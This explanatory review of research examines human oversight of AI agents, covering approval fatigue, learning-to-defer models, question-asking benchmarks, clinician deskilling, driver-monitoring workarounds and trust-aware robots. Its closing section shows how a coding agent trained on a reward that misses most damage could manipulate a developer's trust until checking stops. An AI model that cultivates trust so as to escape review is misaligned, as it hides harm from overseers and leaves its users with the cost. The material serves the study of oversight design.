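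The weakest assumption is that people catch more of an AI's oversteps when a larger share of its questions are about oversteps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of supervising a simulated assistant in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to decide on all 18 blocked 60% of those seven. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, which raised the share of questions about oversteps from 39% to 70%. This group blocked slightly fewer of the seven, 54%.

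A third group wrote their own rules for when the assistant should act, ask or stop. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. They received only 11 requests on average, so fewer requests did not make them stricter. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show that.

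Yan's experiment is a poor guide to a developer's hundredth request of the day. Participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for much fatigue, and even the lower precision was far above what a developer normally sees. Some of the "overreach" may also have been welcome, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But if catch rates really don't depend on precision, asking about fewer actions can save the developer time but can't catch more harm.

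*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and becomes less reliable with each one after that. An AI model scored 125 coding actions for risk, and the simulation varied how many of them went to the reviewer. When the reviewer was asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The lowest share, 42%, got through when the reviewer was asked about 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows how asking less could be safer but doesn't establish that it is. Two-thirds of the actions also needed a person to approve or block them, so the best rate of asking would be very different if only 1% of an agent's actions were harmful.

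The simulation also shows how hard it can be to rank actions by risk. Turan had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and the system had to ask about nearly every safe action to be sure of asking about every dangerous one. If the reviewer never tired, asking about almost everything would have been the best policy. The meaning of "riskiest" was also unclear. When an AI model rated the actions while playing three different reviewers, the cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

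By reading an agent's requests, a developer can estimate request precision, the share of requests that involve a harmful action, but not the share of harmful actions the agent asks about. Ten requests with one harmful action among them look the same whether the agent missed one other harmful action or nine. To find out, someone has to review the 190 actions the agent took without asking.

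## How does an AI learn when to defer, and what if the person changes?

An agent that asks about ten of its 200 daily actions needs a way to choose those ten. Researchers have a mathematical theory of how to do this, called learning to defer, for AI systems that sort cases into categories, such as chest X-rays by diagnosis. Language-model agents learn to ask through other kinds of training, which have less theory behind them. Most of this work assumes that the person is equally accurate at all times. Two research groups dropped that assumption in 2026, but this creates a new problem, because an AI that defers less to a struggling person also learns less about whether the person has recovered.

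### The classifier and the rejector

A learning-to-defer system has two parts. A classifier predicts the answer to each case, and a rejector decides whether to use that prediction or pass the case to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version, in which both parts share one loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

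(1 − r) × [classifier is wrong] + r × [person is wrong]

Here r is 0 if the classifier decides and 1 if the person does. Each bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts only the mistakes of whoever made the decision.

The best rule is therefore to defer when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's best answer. Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a 70% chance of showing pneumonia, 20% of showing fluid around the lungs and 10% of showing healthy lungs. If a radiologist diagnoses such images correctly 80% of the time, the system should defer. If the classifier gives a clearer image a 95% chance of showing healthy lungs, it should decide alone, even if the radiologist is right about such images 93% of the time.

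Training a network on this loss directly is hard. Training works by nudging the network's weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a tiny nudge usually changes no decision, so the loss stays the same. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute, or surrogate loss, that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives every answer a probability, including "defer", and these add up to 1. The loss on each training case is

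−log P(correct answer) − [person was right] × log P(defer).

The first term raises the probability of the correct answer. The second raises the probability of deferring, but only on cases the person got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this surrogate leads to the same rule as before. If the person's chance of being right is α, the trained network gives "defer" a probability of α / (1 + α) and gives every other answer its true probability divided by 1 + α. "Defer" therefore gets the highest probability exactly when α is larger than the true probability of the most likely answer. For the uncertain X-ray, the network would give 44% to "defer", 39% to pneumonia, 11% to fluid and 6% to healthy.

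Now suppose the radiologist gets only 60% of such images right late in the afternoon. The classifier, at 70%, has become the better choice. But the network learned its 44% from the radiologist's average performance, so it keeps deferring.

### Learning around the person's weaknesses

A developer of such a system can train the classifier first and add the rejector afterwards, or train both together. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches. Joint training lets the classifier focus on the cases the person handles badly, but it needs the person's answers on all the training cases. Staged training can also use the many cases the person never looked at.

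Joint training has a hidden risk if the person changes. Suppose 60 of every 100 X-rays come from adults and 40 from children, and that a small classifier can learn only one group well, reaching 90% accuracy on that group and 50% on the other. The radiologist is right about 95% of the adults and 60% of the children. Staged training produces a classifier for adults, because there are more of them, and the rejector then sends everything to the radiologist, who is better at both groups. Joint training produces a classifier for children and leaves the adults to the radiologist. The table gives the number of correct diagnoses per 100 X-rays, before and after the radiologist gets worse at adults, assuming that the rejector adjusts perfectly:

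| | Radiologist right about 95% of adults | Radiologist right about 60% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training | 81 | 78 |
| Joint training | 93 | 72 |

The jointly trained system does much better at first, but it has no good substitute for the radiologist.

Joint training should matter less for large models. Charusaie and colleagues proved that its greatest possible advantage shrinks as the classifier's ability to fit complex patterns grows relative to the rejector's. For example, a classifier that can learn to handle both adults and children doesn't have to specialize in one group.

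### When some mistakes cost more

The basic rule counts all mistakes equally, which would be dangerous in a coding agent. If an action has a 5% chance of being harmful, an agent that labels it harmless is right 95% of the time, so it would defer only to a developer who judges such actions correctly at least 95% of the time. The loss that Charusaie and colleagues use can also include penalties for deciding alone and for consulting the person.

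In the earlier example, reading an action takes half a minute and repairing a harmful one takes 50 minutes. If an action has a 5% chance of harm, acting without asking therefore leads to an average of 2.5 minutes of repair. Asking takes half a minute and saves, on average, 2.5 minutes multiplied by the developer's catch rate. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the catch rate is above 20%, ignoring harmless actions that the developer stops by mistake.

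The agent should therefore ask a developer who catches 60% of harmful actions. But Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 14%, and an agent that correctly minimised this loss would not ask them. Nobody would then examine the action. The silent form of neglect can come from an agent that follows the optimal rule and models the person accurately. The agent could also drop the action, but that makes sense only if the developer can do without it.

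### Teaching language-model agents to ask

Language-model agents rarely choose from a fixed list of answers, so researchers mostly train them by reinforcement learning with a simulated user. The simulated user knows what the task requires and answers the agent's questions about it. When a task goes well, it can be hard to tell which questions deserve credit. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, frozen model assigns to the correct answer. If a reply raises that probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, before weighting.

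Rewarding useful questions alone could produce an agent that never stops asking, so researchers also put a price on interruptions. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents to clarify requests for research reports, gives full marks for asking one question at a time and half marks for two, and penalises repeated and irrelevant questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) caps the number of questions and scores each session as

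task reward − λ × attention cost,

where λ is the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. The cost depends on how demanding and how justified each request is.

The simulated user can also be impatient. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant with a user who answers a fixed number of questions, and another with a user whose time runs out at a point the assistant can't predict. The unpredictable cutoff is meant to teach the second assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

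Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how well agents ask. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each. Most of the gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick" pit stops in a motor race without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who supplied the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

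| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, and just over half of its questions were relevant. But it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

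The benchmark is harsh because a single unresolved gap fails the task. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 41% of the time. The models also date from early 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current agents ask about gaps.

The more lasting result is that training helped a model ask better questions and solve more tasks. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had asked about. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it had learned something general about recognising missing information.

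These numbers also determine how precise the agent's questions must be. In a task with four gaps, a relevant question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in all. Asking then raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the question is relevant exceeds about 15%. Whoever sets the rewards therefore also decides how many pointless questions a person will get. The fiftieth pointless question carries the same penalty as the first, and the simulated person answers both with equal care, so the agent gets no signal that its early questions might affect how carefully someone reads the later ones.

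When a person's advantage is easy to see, more recent models can be very selective about involving them. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models and people shared a maze in which each controlled one figure and either could reach the target. On each turn, the model moved its own figure or gave the move to the person. GPT 5.6 Sol and two other models that could solve the mazes alone involved the person in about 80% of first moves when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. Command R, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, showed no such pattern.

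Four of the researchers played the human part, so we can learn little about ordinary users from the study. The models could also work out from the map who was closer, whereas a coding agent has no similar guide to how carefully its user is reading on a given day. Even when the models let the person move first, they always recommended a direction.

### A person who gets tired

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let the person's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled in a session. Their simulated people first warm up and then tire along an S-shaped curve. In one example curve, applied to a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 deferred cases, and then falls to 85% after 75 and about 72% after 100.

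Every deferral now also leaves the person slightly more tired for the next case. The system has to decide whether to defer a moderately hard case or save the person for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives the current case and the number of cases the person has handled, and it earns a reward when the final answer is right. Designers also set upper and lower limits on the person's share of cases, and penalties increase automatically during training if the system goes outside them. For example, with limits of 55% and 65%, the system handles about 40% of cases itself (its coverage).

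They compared this method with four older ones on four sets of images, using accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. It beat the best older method by 3 points on everyday images in 100 categories (74.0 against 71.0), and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets. The advantage depended on how quickly people tired. When people stayed accurate throughout, it was 0.8 points if the methods had trained on that pattern and about 2.5 if they had not. When people's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, it was 5 points if the methods had trained on that decline and about 4 if they had not.

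All the people in these experiments were simulated. In one test, Zhang and colleagues took a real fatigue pattern from radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but applied it to a simulated expert looking at images of colon tissue. The method again did best.

The simulation treats every case as equally tiring, and people recover only between sessions. It also assumes that a case handled by the AI doesn't tire the person at all. This second assumption suits a radiologist who reads only the images they receive, but it is less plausible for a developer who is supposed to watch an agent between requests, since people also detect less the longer they watch.

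### A person whose accuracy drifts

A count of cases doesn't show whether someone slept badly or has lost interest. Mou and colleagues instead give the rejector a record of whether the person's recent decisions were right. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, combines this record with the current case. The classifier stays fixed, and only the deferral decision changes over time.

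In their first experiment, Mou and colleagues modelled simulated experts on three people who had each labelled 200 small photographs. One person was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got sharply worse. Another had a brief lapse and recovered, and the third improved, stayed accurate and then declined. Tracking these changes raised the accuracy of the whole system from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

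In a second experiment, the performance of simulated radiologists drifted over a working week. The system's average score for telling X-rays with a given finding from those without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In tests with simulated moderators of hate speech, whose accuracy followed three invented curves, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

Drift this large may be unusual. Only 18 of the 2,571 people who labelled the photographs lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second half of their session, and the experts were modelled on three of them. At a realistic size, the radiologists' drift was too small to change any deferral decision during the week, so the researchers amplified it. They describe the result as a stress test, which is fair, but it means nobody yet knows how much a hospital would gain.

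The record of right and wrong answers also contributed little. In the photograph experiment, withholding it lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, because the simulated experts followed the same curve in testing as in training, and a picture's place in the sequence already revealed much of their accuracy. The record was more useful when an expert departed from the usual pattern, adding between 0.2 and 0.6 points during an unexpected 15-point drop.

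### When the system stops finding out

When the person becomes less accurate, both methods raise coverage, which means the system defers less often. This is correct at the time, but the system learns whether the person is right only on the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the person's accuracy recovers.

Suppose an AI system classifies 85% of hard cases correctly, and a radiologist who normally gets 92% right has dropped to 75%. The system stops deferring to the radiologist. A week later the radiologist has recovered, but the system's latest evidence still comes from the bad spell. If it never defers again, it will make 7 more mistakes per 100 hard cases than it would by deferring.

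The system did not get stuck like this in the experiments. After a drop lasting five cases, its advantage over ordinary learning to defer returned to the usual level. But such a short drop is an easy test, especially for a system that has learned when the person normally does well.

Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather evidence, which researchers call exploration. If the system in the example gets 100 hard cases a day and defers five of them at random, it causes one extra mistake every two days while the radiologist is still doing badly. Once the radiologist has recovered, a system that had estimated a 10% chance of recovery would need about 26 deferred cases, or five days, before its estimates favored deferring again. Exploration is worth it here because it limits the avoidable mistakes after recovery to about five days, when they would otherwise continue indefinitely.

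*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends learning to defer to cases where the system learns only about the options it chooses and where experts come and go. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that errors in learning about experts also affect which experts the system asks later, so a mistaken early impression can last. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, which uses simulated driving, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) build exploration in from the start. Their algorithm assumes that a driver it has seldom observed is as good as the evidence allows, so it hands over control often enough to learn how good the driver is. They proved that its average loss relative to the best possible policy shrinks towards zero over time. For simplicity they assumed that people don't change their behaviour because of the switching, though they expect the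 results to extend to people whose behaviour changes smoothly.

Exploration is much harder for a coding agent. If 1% of actions are harmful, five randomly chosen requests a day would include a harmful one only about every 20 days, so the agent would learn almost nothing about the developer's catch rate. The developer would also get five more requests a day, nearly all of them pointless. Seeded tests would supply the evidence faster. Without them, once the developer stops checking, neither has evidence about the other's errors.

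Even when the system gets feedback, that feedback may mislead it. As a classifier improves, it keeps more of the easy cases and defers only the hardest. The person's success rate on deferred cases then falls, even if their skill hasn't changed. A system that treated this as a decline in skill would defer still less. This problem could not arise in the simulations of Mou and colleagues, because their experts were equally accurate on easy and hard cases at any given moment.

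### Loss of practice

A person who gets fewer cases also gets less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. But unusual situations demand more skill than routine ones, and the operator's skill fades without routine work to maintain it. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned during years of manual control, and that later operators won't have had that experience. Operators may need more deliberate training as automation improves.

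Some of the most direct evidence with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system did without it. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

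According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected.

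The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and general trends as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against attributing the drop to AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

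| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of these six doctors got worse and three got better.

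The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish drop could be temporary, ending once AI is gone. That seems plausible, because doctors with thousands of examinations behind them are unlikely to lose much of their skill in three months, but they could easily get used to searching less actively when a machine usually helps. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when they had AI assistance.

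In both studies the doctors kept examining patients themselves while the AI marked the screen. An AI that handled most cases by itself would take away far more practice, so these results may underestimate how much skill doctors lose as an AI decides more cases alone.

### Fatigue, complacency or lost skill

Giving a tired person fewer cases is sensible because they make fewer mistakes that day and can return rested. In the data that Mou and colleagues used, radiologists' reports got worse over the working day and partly recovered after lunch.

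The same relief can harm someone who has lost skill, because it removes the practice they need to regain it. It could help or harm someone who has become complacent. If the AI stops asking pointless questions, the person may pay more attention to the remaining ones. But if it stops asking about the kinds of action on which the person has missed errors, the person sees fewer problems and has even less reason to check.

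A record of right and wrong answers looks much the same in all three cases. The lower limit on the person's workload that Zhang and colleagues use to control coverage would at least maintain some practice and provide some evidence. But it would not reveal the cause of a decline. To find that, someone would have to vary the conditions. If the radiologist whose accuracy on difficult images fell from 80% to 60% is back at 80% after a weekend off, the likely cause was fatigue. If accuracy recovers as soon as the radiologist knows that no AI will read the images, complacency is more likely. If it stays at 60% under both conditions, the radiologist probably needs more cases, but a system that responds only to the accuracy figure would send fewer.

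## What have experiments found where machine and person both adjust?

Many cars already monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Partial driving automation steers, holds a chosen speed and slows for traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it fails. Carmakers therefore add reminders for inattentive drivers, and some systems shut off if the driver ignores the reminders.

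The car usually follows a fixed rule, so its response changes from second to second with the driver's behaviour, but only the driver learns. Researchers have followed some drivers long enough to see what they learned.

### Learning the timing of reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation before through their first month with a Tesla Model 3. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the study jointly.

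Tesla's Autopilot used small forces on the steering wheel to tell whether the driver was paying attention. If it detected none for a while, it showed a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, a tone sounded. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and the driver couldn't use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Week | Reminders that ended at the first message, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
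|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week drivers got a reminder about every three miles, but they rarely let one escalate. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the consequences became unpleasant. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They stopped most reminders by nudging the wheel, in 3% of cases with a knee or another part of the body.

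The researchers coded video from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. Around reminders that didn't escalate, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share spent on other activities, such as eating or using a phone, rose by 9 points. Glances away from both the road and the car's display also rose by 9 points, but glances at the display fell by 8. Drivers therefore seem to have watched the road about as much as before, at least around reminders.

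The reminders were also justified more often as drivers behaved worse. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders, compared with 43% in the fourth week. Based on these shares and the rates in the table, reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from roughly 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while reminders overall rose 26%. Similarly, if a coding agent's request precision rises, meaning that a larger share of its requests concern real problems, the agent may have become better at choosing what to ask about, or it may be causing more problems.

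The researchers believe lockouts taught drivers to respond sooner. They may be right, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver was already touching the wheel when the first message appeared, so some of these drivers may have thought they were complying.

Nobody measured whether the change made driving more dangerous. Short lapses are probably safer than long ones, but if they come often enough, the driver may never look at the road long enough to notice a hazard. The study also covers only the seconds around reminders, and Mueller and colleagues don't know whether behaviour had settled by the fourth week.

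### A month with Pilot Assist

A second IIHS and MIT study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covered whole highway drives. The researchers lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers did something else with their hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

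Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first group drove before either update. The second group drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering engaged more continuously. The third group drove after the second update, which added colours and escalating sounds to the reminders.

| Group | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Time distracted driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Time distracted driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist data, weeks 3–4 |
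|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| After the first update | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| After both updates | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

The first two groups fit the usual account of complacency. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it, but within a month they were more distracted.

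This pattern is based on very little data, though. The second group's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction, spread over ten drivers, and the first group's increase wasn't statistically significant. The pattern also doesn't add to the evidence in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which reported on the same ten Volvo drivers. IIHS later corrected that article's figures because of errors in the video coding.

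All three groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second half of the month. Perhaps drivers had begun to save it for stretches of road where they wanted to eat or make a call. If so, they might have been choosing sensible moments to relax, as the British railway signallers seemed to do.

The third group provides far more data. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, so their behaviour had either settled within the first two weeks or never changed. They also had the most insistent reminders, but the reminders did not necessarily cause the distraction. The researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways for this group, and had given them training that stressed the benefits of the automation.

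Still, better reminders did not keep these drivers attentive. The car monitored whether they had at least one hand on the wheel, and they did for 98% of their time with Pilot Assist, but they were distracted for a third of that time. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, describes this as ordinary learning, in which people who are taught that nudging the wheel counts as attention learn to do that.

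### Satisfying the monitor without paying attention

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed weaknesses in a system that uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes. It should be harder for an inattentive driver to pass this kind of check than one that relies on a sensor in the steering wheel. In both crashes, a Ford using the company's hands-free system, BlueCruise, hit a stationary vehicle on a highway at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2026.

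BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. In the five seconds before the crash in San Antonio, Texas, the driver looked at the car's central screen for a total of four seconds and at the road three times, never for more than 0.4 seconds. Each glance at the road restarted the timer, so the system classed the driver as attentive. In principle, someone could look away for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for an hour without a warning, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

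The driver may not have known about the timer, and people naturally glance up while reading a screen. Either way, the rule was too easy to satisfy. Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, rewards systems that also add up short glances away from the road. Its standard counts a driver as distracted after a total of ten seconds looking away within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

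In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in the same car model and found that the system classed looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

Train drivers have to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments and studies of working drivers showed this response can become automatic. Drivers kept responding correctly even when their vigilance and awareness of the situation had declined. Only the drivers adapted, because the device required the same response every time.

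Approval fatigue may be the same kind of habit. If so, requiring a second click or a scroll to the bottom of the request would probably just add a step that developers also do automatically.

Bosch and colleagues looked for signs of fatigue that drivers can't produce by habit. They tested 14 professional train drivers in a simulator and 6 on a real train, before and after a tiring hour-long memory task. Heart rate variability and breathing rate changed as expected in both settings, but brain activity, blinking and behavioural measures showed no clear pattern. The sample is small. Slower breathing also shows only that the body is less aroused, so an alert driver on a quiet line might have a similar reading to one who has stopped watching.

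For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driving automation. The car switched its automation off when it detected that drivers weren't vigilant enough. Drivers also monitored the car and switched the automation off when they expected it to fail. New software releases led some drivers to briefly test the system's limits or to stop using it for a while.

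That last finding is encouraging because it suggests people can treat an update as a reason to check again. But Nordhoff recruited through online Tesla communities, whose members probably notice updates more than most drivers do. Many people who use a coding agent may not know that the model behind it has changed.

### Handing the task back

A machine can give people something to do instead of reminding them to pay attention. Adaptive automation moves tasks between machine and person as conditions change.

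Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation like the ones in which Parasuraman had earlier found complacency. A computer again looked after the gauges. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, one group had to look after the gauges themselves for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to do this. For everyone else, the computer kept the task throughout.

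In the first 40 minutes, all participants detected few of the computer's failures. The two groups that were then given the task back for ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures than before once the computer took over again.

Checking therefore rose, and the improvement appeared in the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment. It is unclear whether the improvement would last a week, or what caused it. People who monitor the gauges by hand must handle every malfunction, including those the computer would normally fix. The ten minutes of manual control may therefore have worked like the bursts of common targets that helped people find rare ones in visual search. The change of activity may also have interrupted their daydreaming.

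In the group where the handover depended on performance, machine and person each responded to the other, though the machine did so only once. Handing the task back to everyone also worked, so the machine may not have to identify complacent people, which requires seeded tests outside an experiment.

Later designs are meant to avoid this requirement by responding to workload or bodily signals. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared handovers triggered by heart rate with those triggered by performance. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range. It cites seven studies, including the 1996 experiment, in which adaptive automation had benefits such as better performance, lower workload or preserved skills.

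Taking over some of a person's tasks can help if they are overloaded but, as with deferral, can make them check less if they are complacent. A system that takes over tasks when workload is high therefore also has to return them when workload is low.

Another option is to keep the person involved all the time. Some cars let the driver make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and careful drivers may have been more likely to buy those cars. A coding agent might keep a developer involved in a similar way by letting them edit its plan while it works, instead of only approving or rejecting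 it.

### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can also choose its actions partly for their effect on the person. This is closer to co-adaptation, because the robot estimates something about the person and changes its behaviour as that estimate changes.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) modelled people and robots who prefer different ways of doing a shared task, such as turning a table to carry it through a door. They defined a person's adaptability as the probability of switching to the robot's approach after seeing that the two disagree. The robot estimates this as they work. If the person seems adaptable, the robot keeps trying the better approach. If not, it switches to the person's approach, because insisting would lose the person's trust. In their experiments, teams performed better with this robot than with one that simply adapted to the person, and people trusted it about as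 much.

The people and the robot both adapted, but within a single task. The experiments measured which approach people chose and how much they trusted the robot, not whether they checked its work. A person who switches to the robot's approach may not think it is better. The causal-inference analysts who followed their agent's hidden preference were adaptable in this sense too.

In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues included trust in a robot's planning. The robot had to clear a table while a person watched and could step in. It estimated the person's trust from whether they intervened, and predicted how each of its actions would change that trust. The robot learned to clear the cheap, sturdy objects first and leave the wine glass until the person trusted it more. Teams did better with this robot, both in a simulation with 201 participants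 and with a real robot and 20 participants.

Interventions are the closest equivalent to checking in this experiment, and the robot succeeded partly by making them rarer. That is an improvement if the robot can handle a wine glass safely, because the person no longer wastes effort stopping it. But the same strategy would also reduce interventions with a clumsier robot. In Guo and Yang's model of trust, ten straight successes raise trust from 0.50 to 0.83, regardless of how hard the tasks were. A robot that handles bottles perfectly but breaks four in ten glasses could therefore bring trust to 0.83 by moving only bottles, and then reach for a glass. People who trust a machine separately for each kind of task would be less easily misled.

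Chen and colleagues also found signs that maximising trust doesn't by itself maximise the team's performance. If a planner's reward counts every broken glass, leaving a doubtful person doubtful can score higher than gaining their trust. The danger arises when the reward leaves out some of the damage.

Suppose a company trains its coding agent to save developers' time. As before, the agent takes 200 actions a day, two of them harmful, and each action takes half a minute to read. Repairing a harmful action takes 150 minutes, and a developer who reads everything catches both. But when a harmful action goes through, someone traces the damage to the agent only one time in ten, and only traced damage lowers the reward.

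| | Minutes spent reading | Minutes of repair | Real cost in minutes | Cost the reward counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reads every action | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The developer trusts the agent and reads none | 0 | 300 | 300 | 30 |

When the developer doesn't read, the company loses 200 more minutes a day, but the agent's measured result improves by 70 minutes. If the agent can influence how much the developer trusts it, for example by doing easy work first or writing confident summaries, training will strengthen whatever makes the developer stop reading. The reward would be higher with a developer who reads everything only if someone traced more than a third of the damage.

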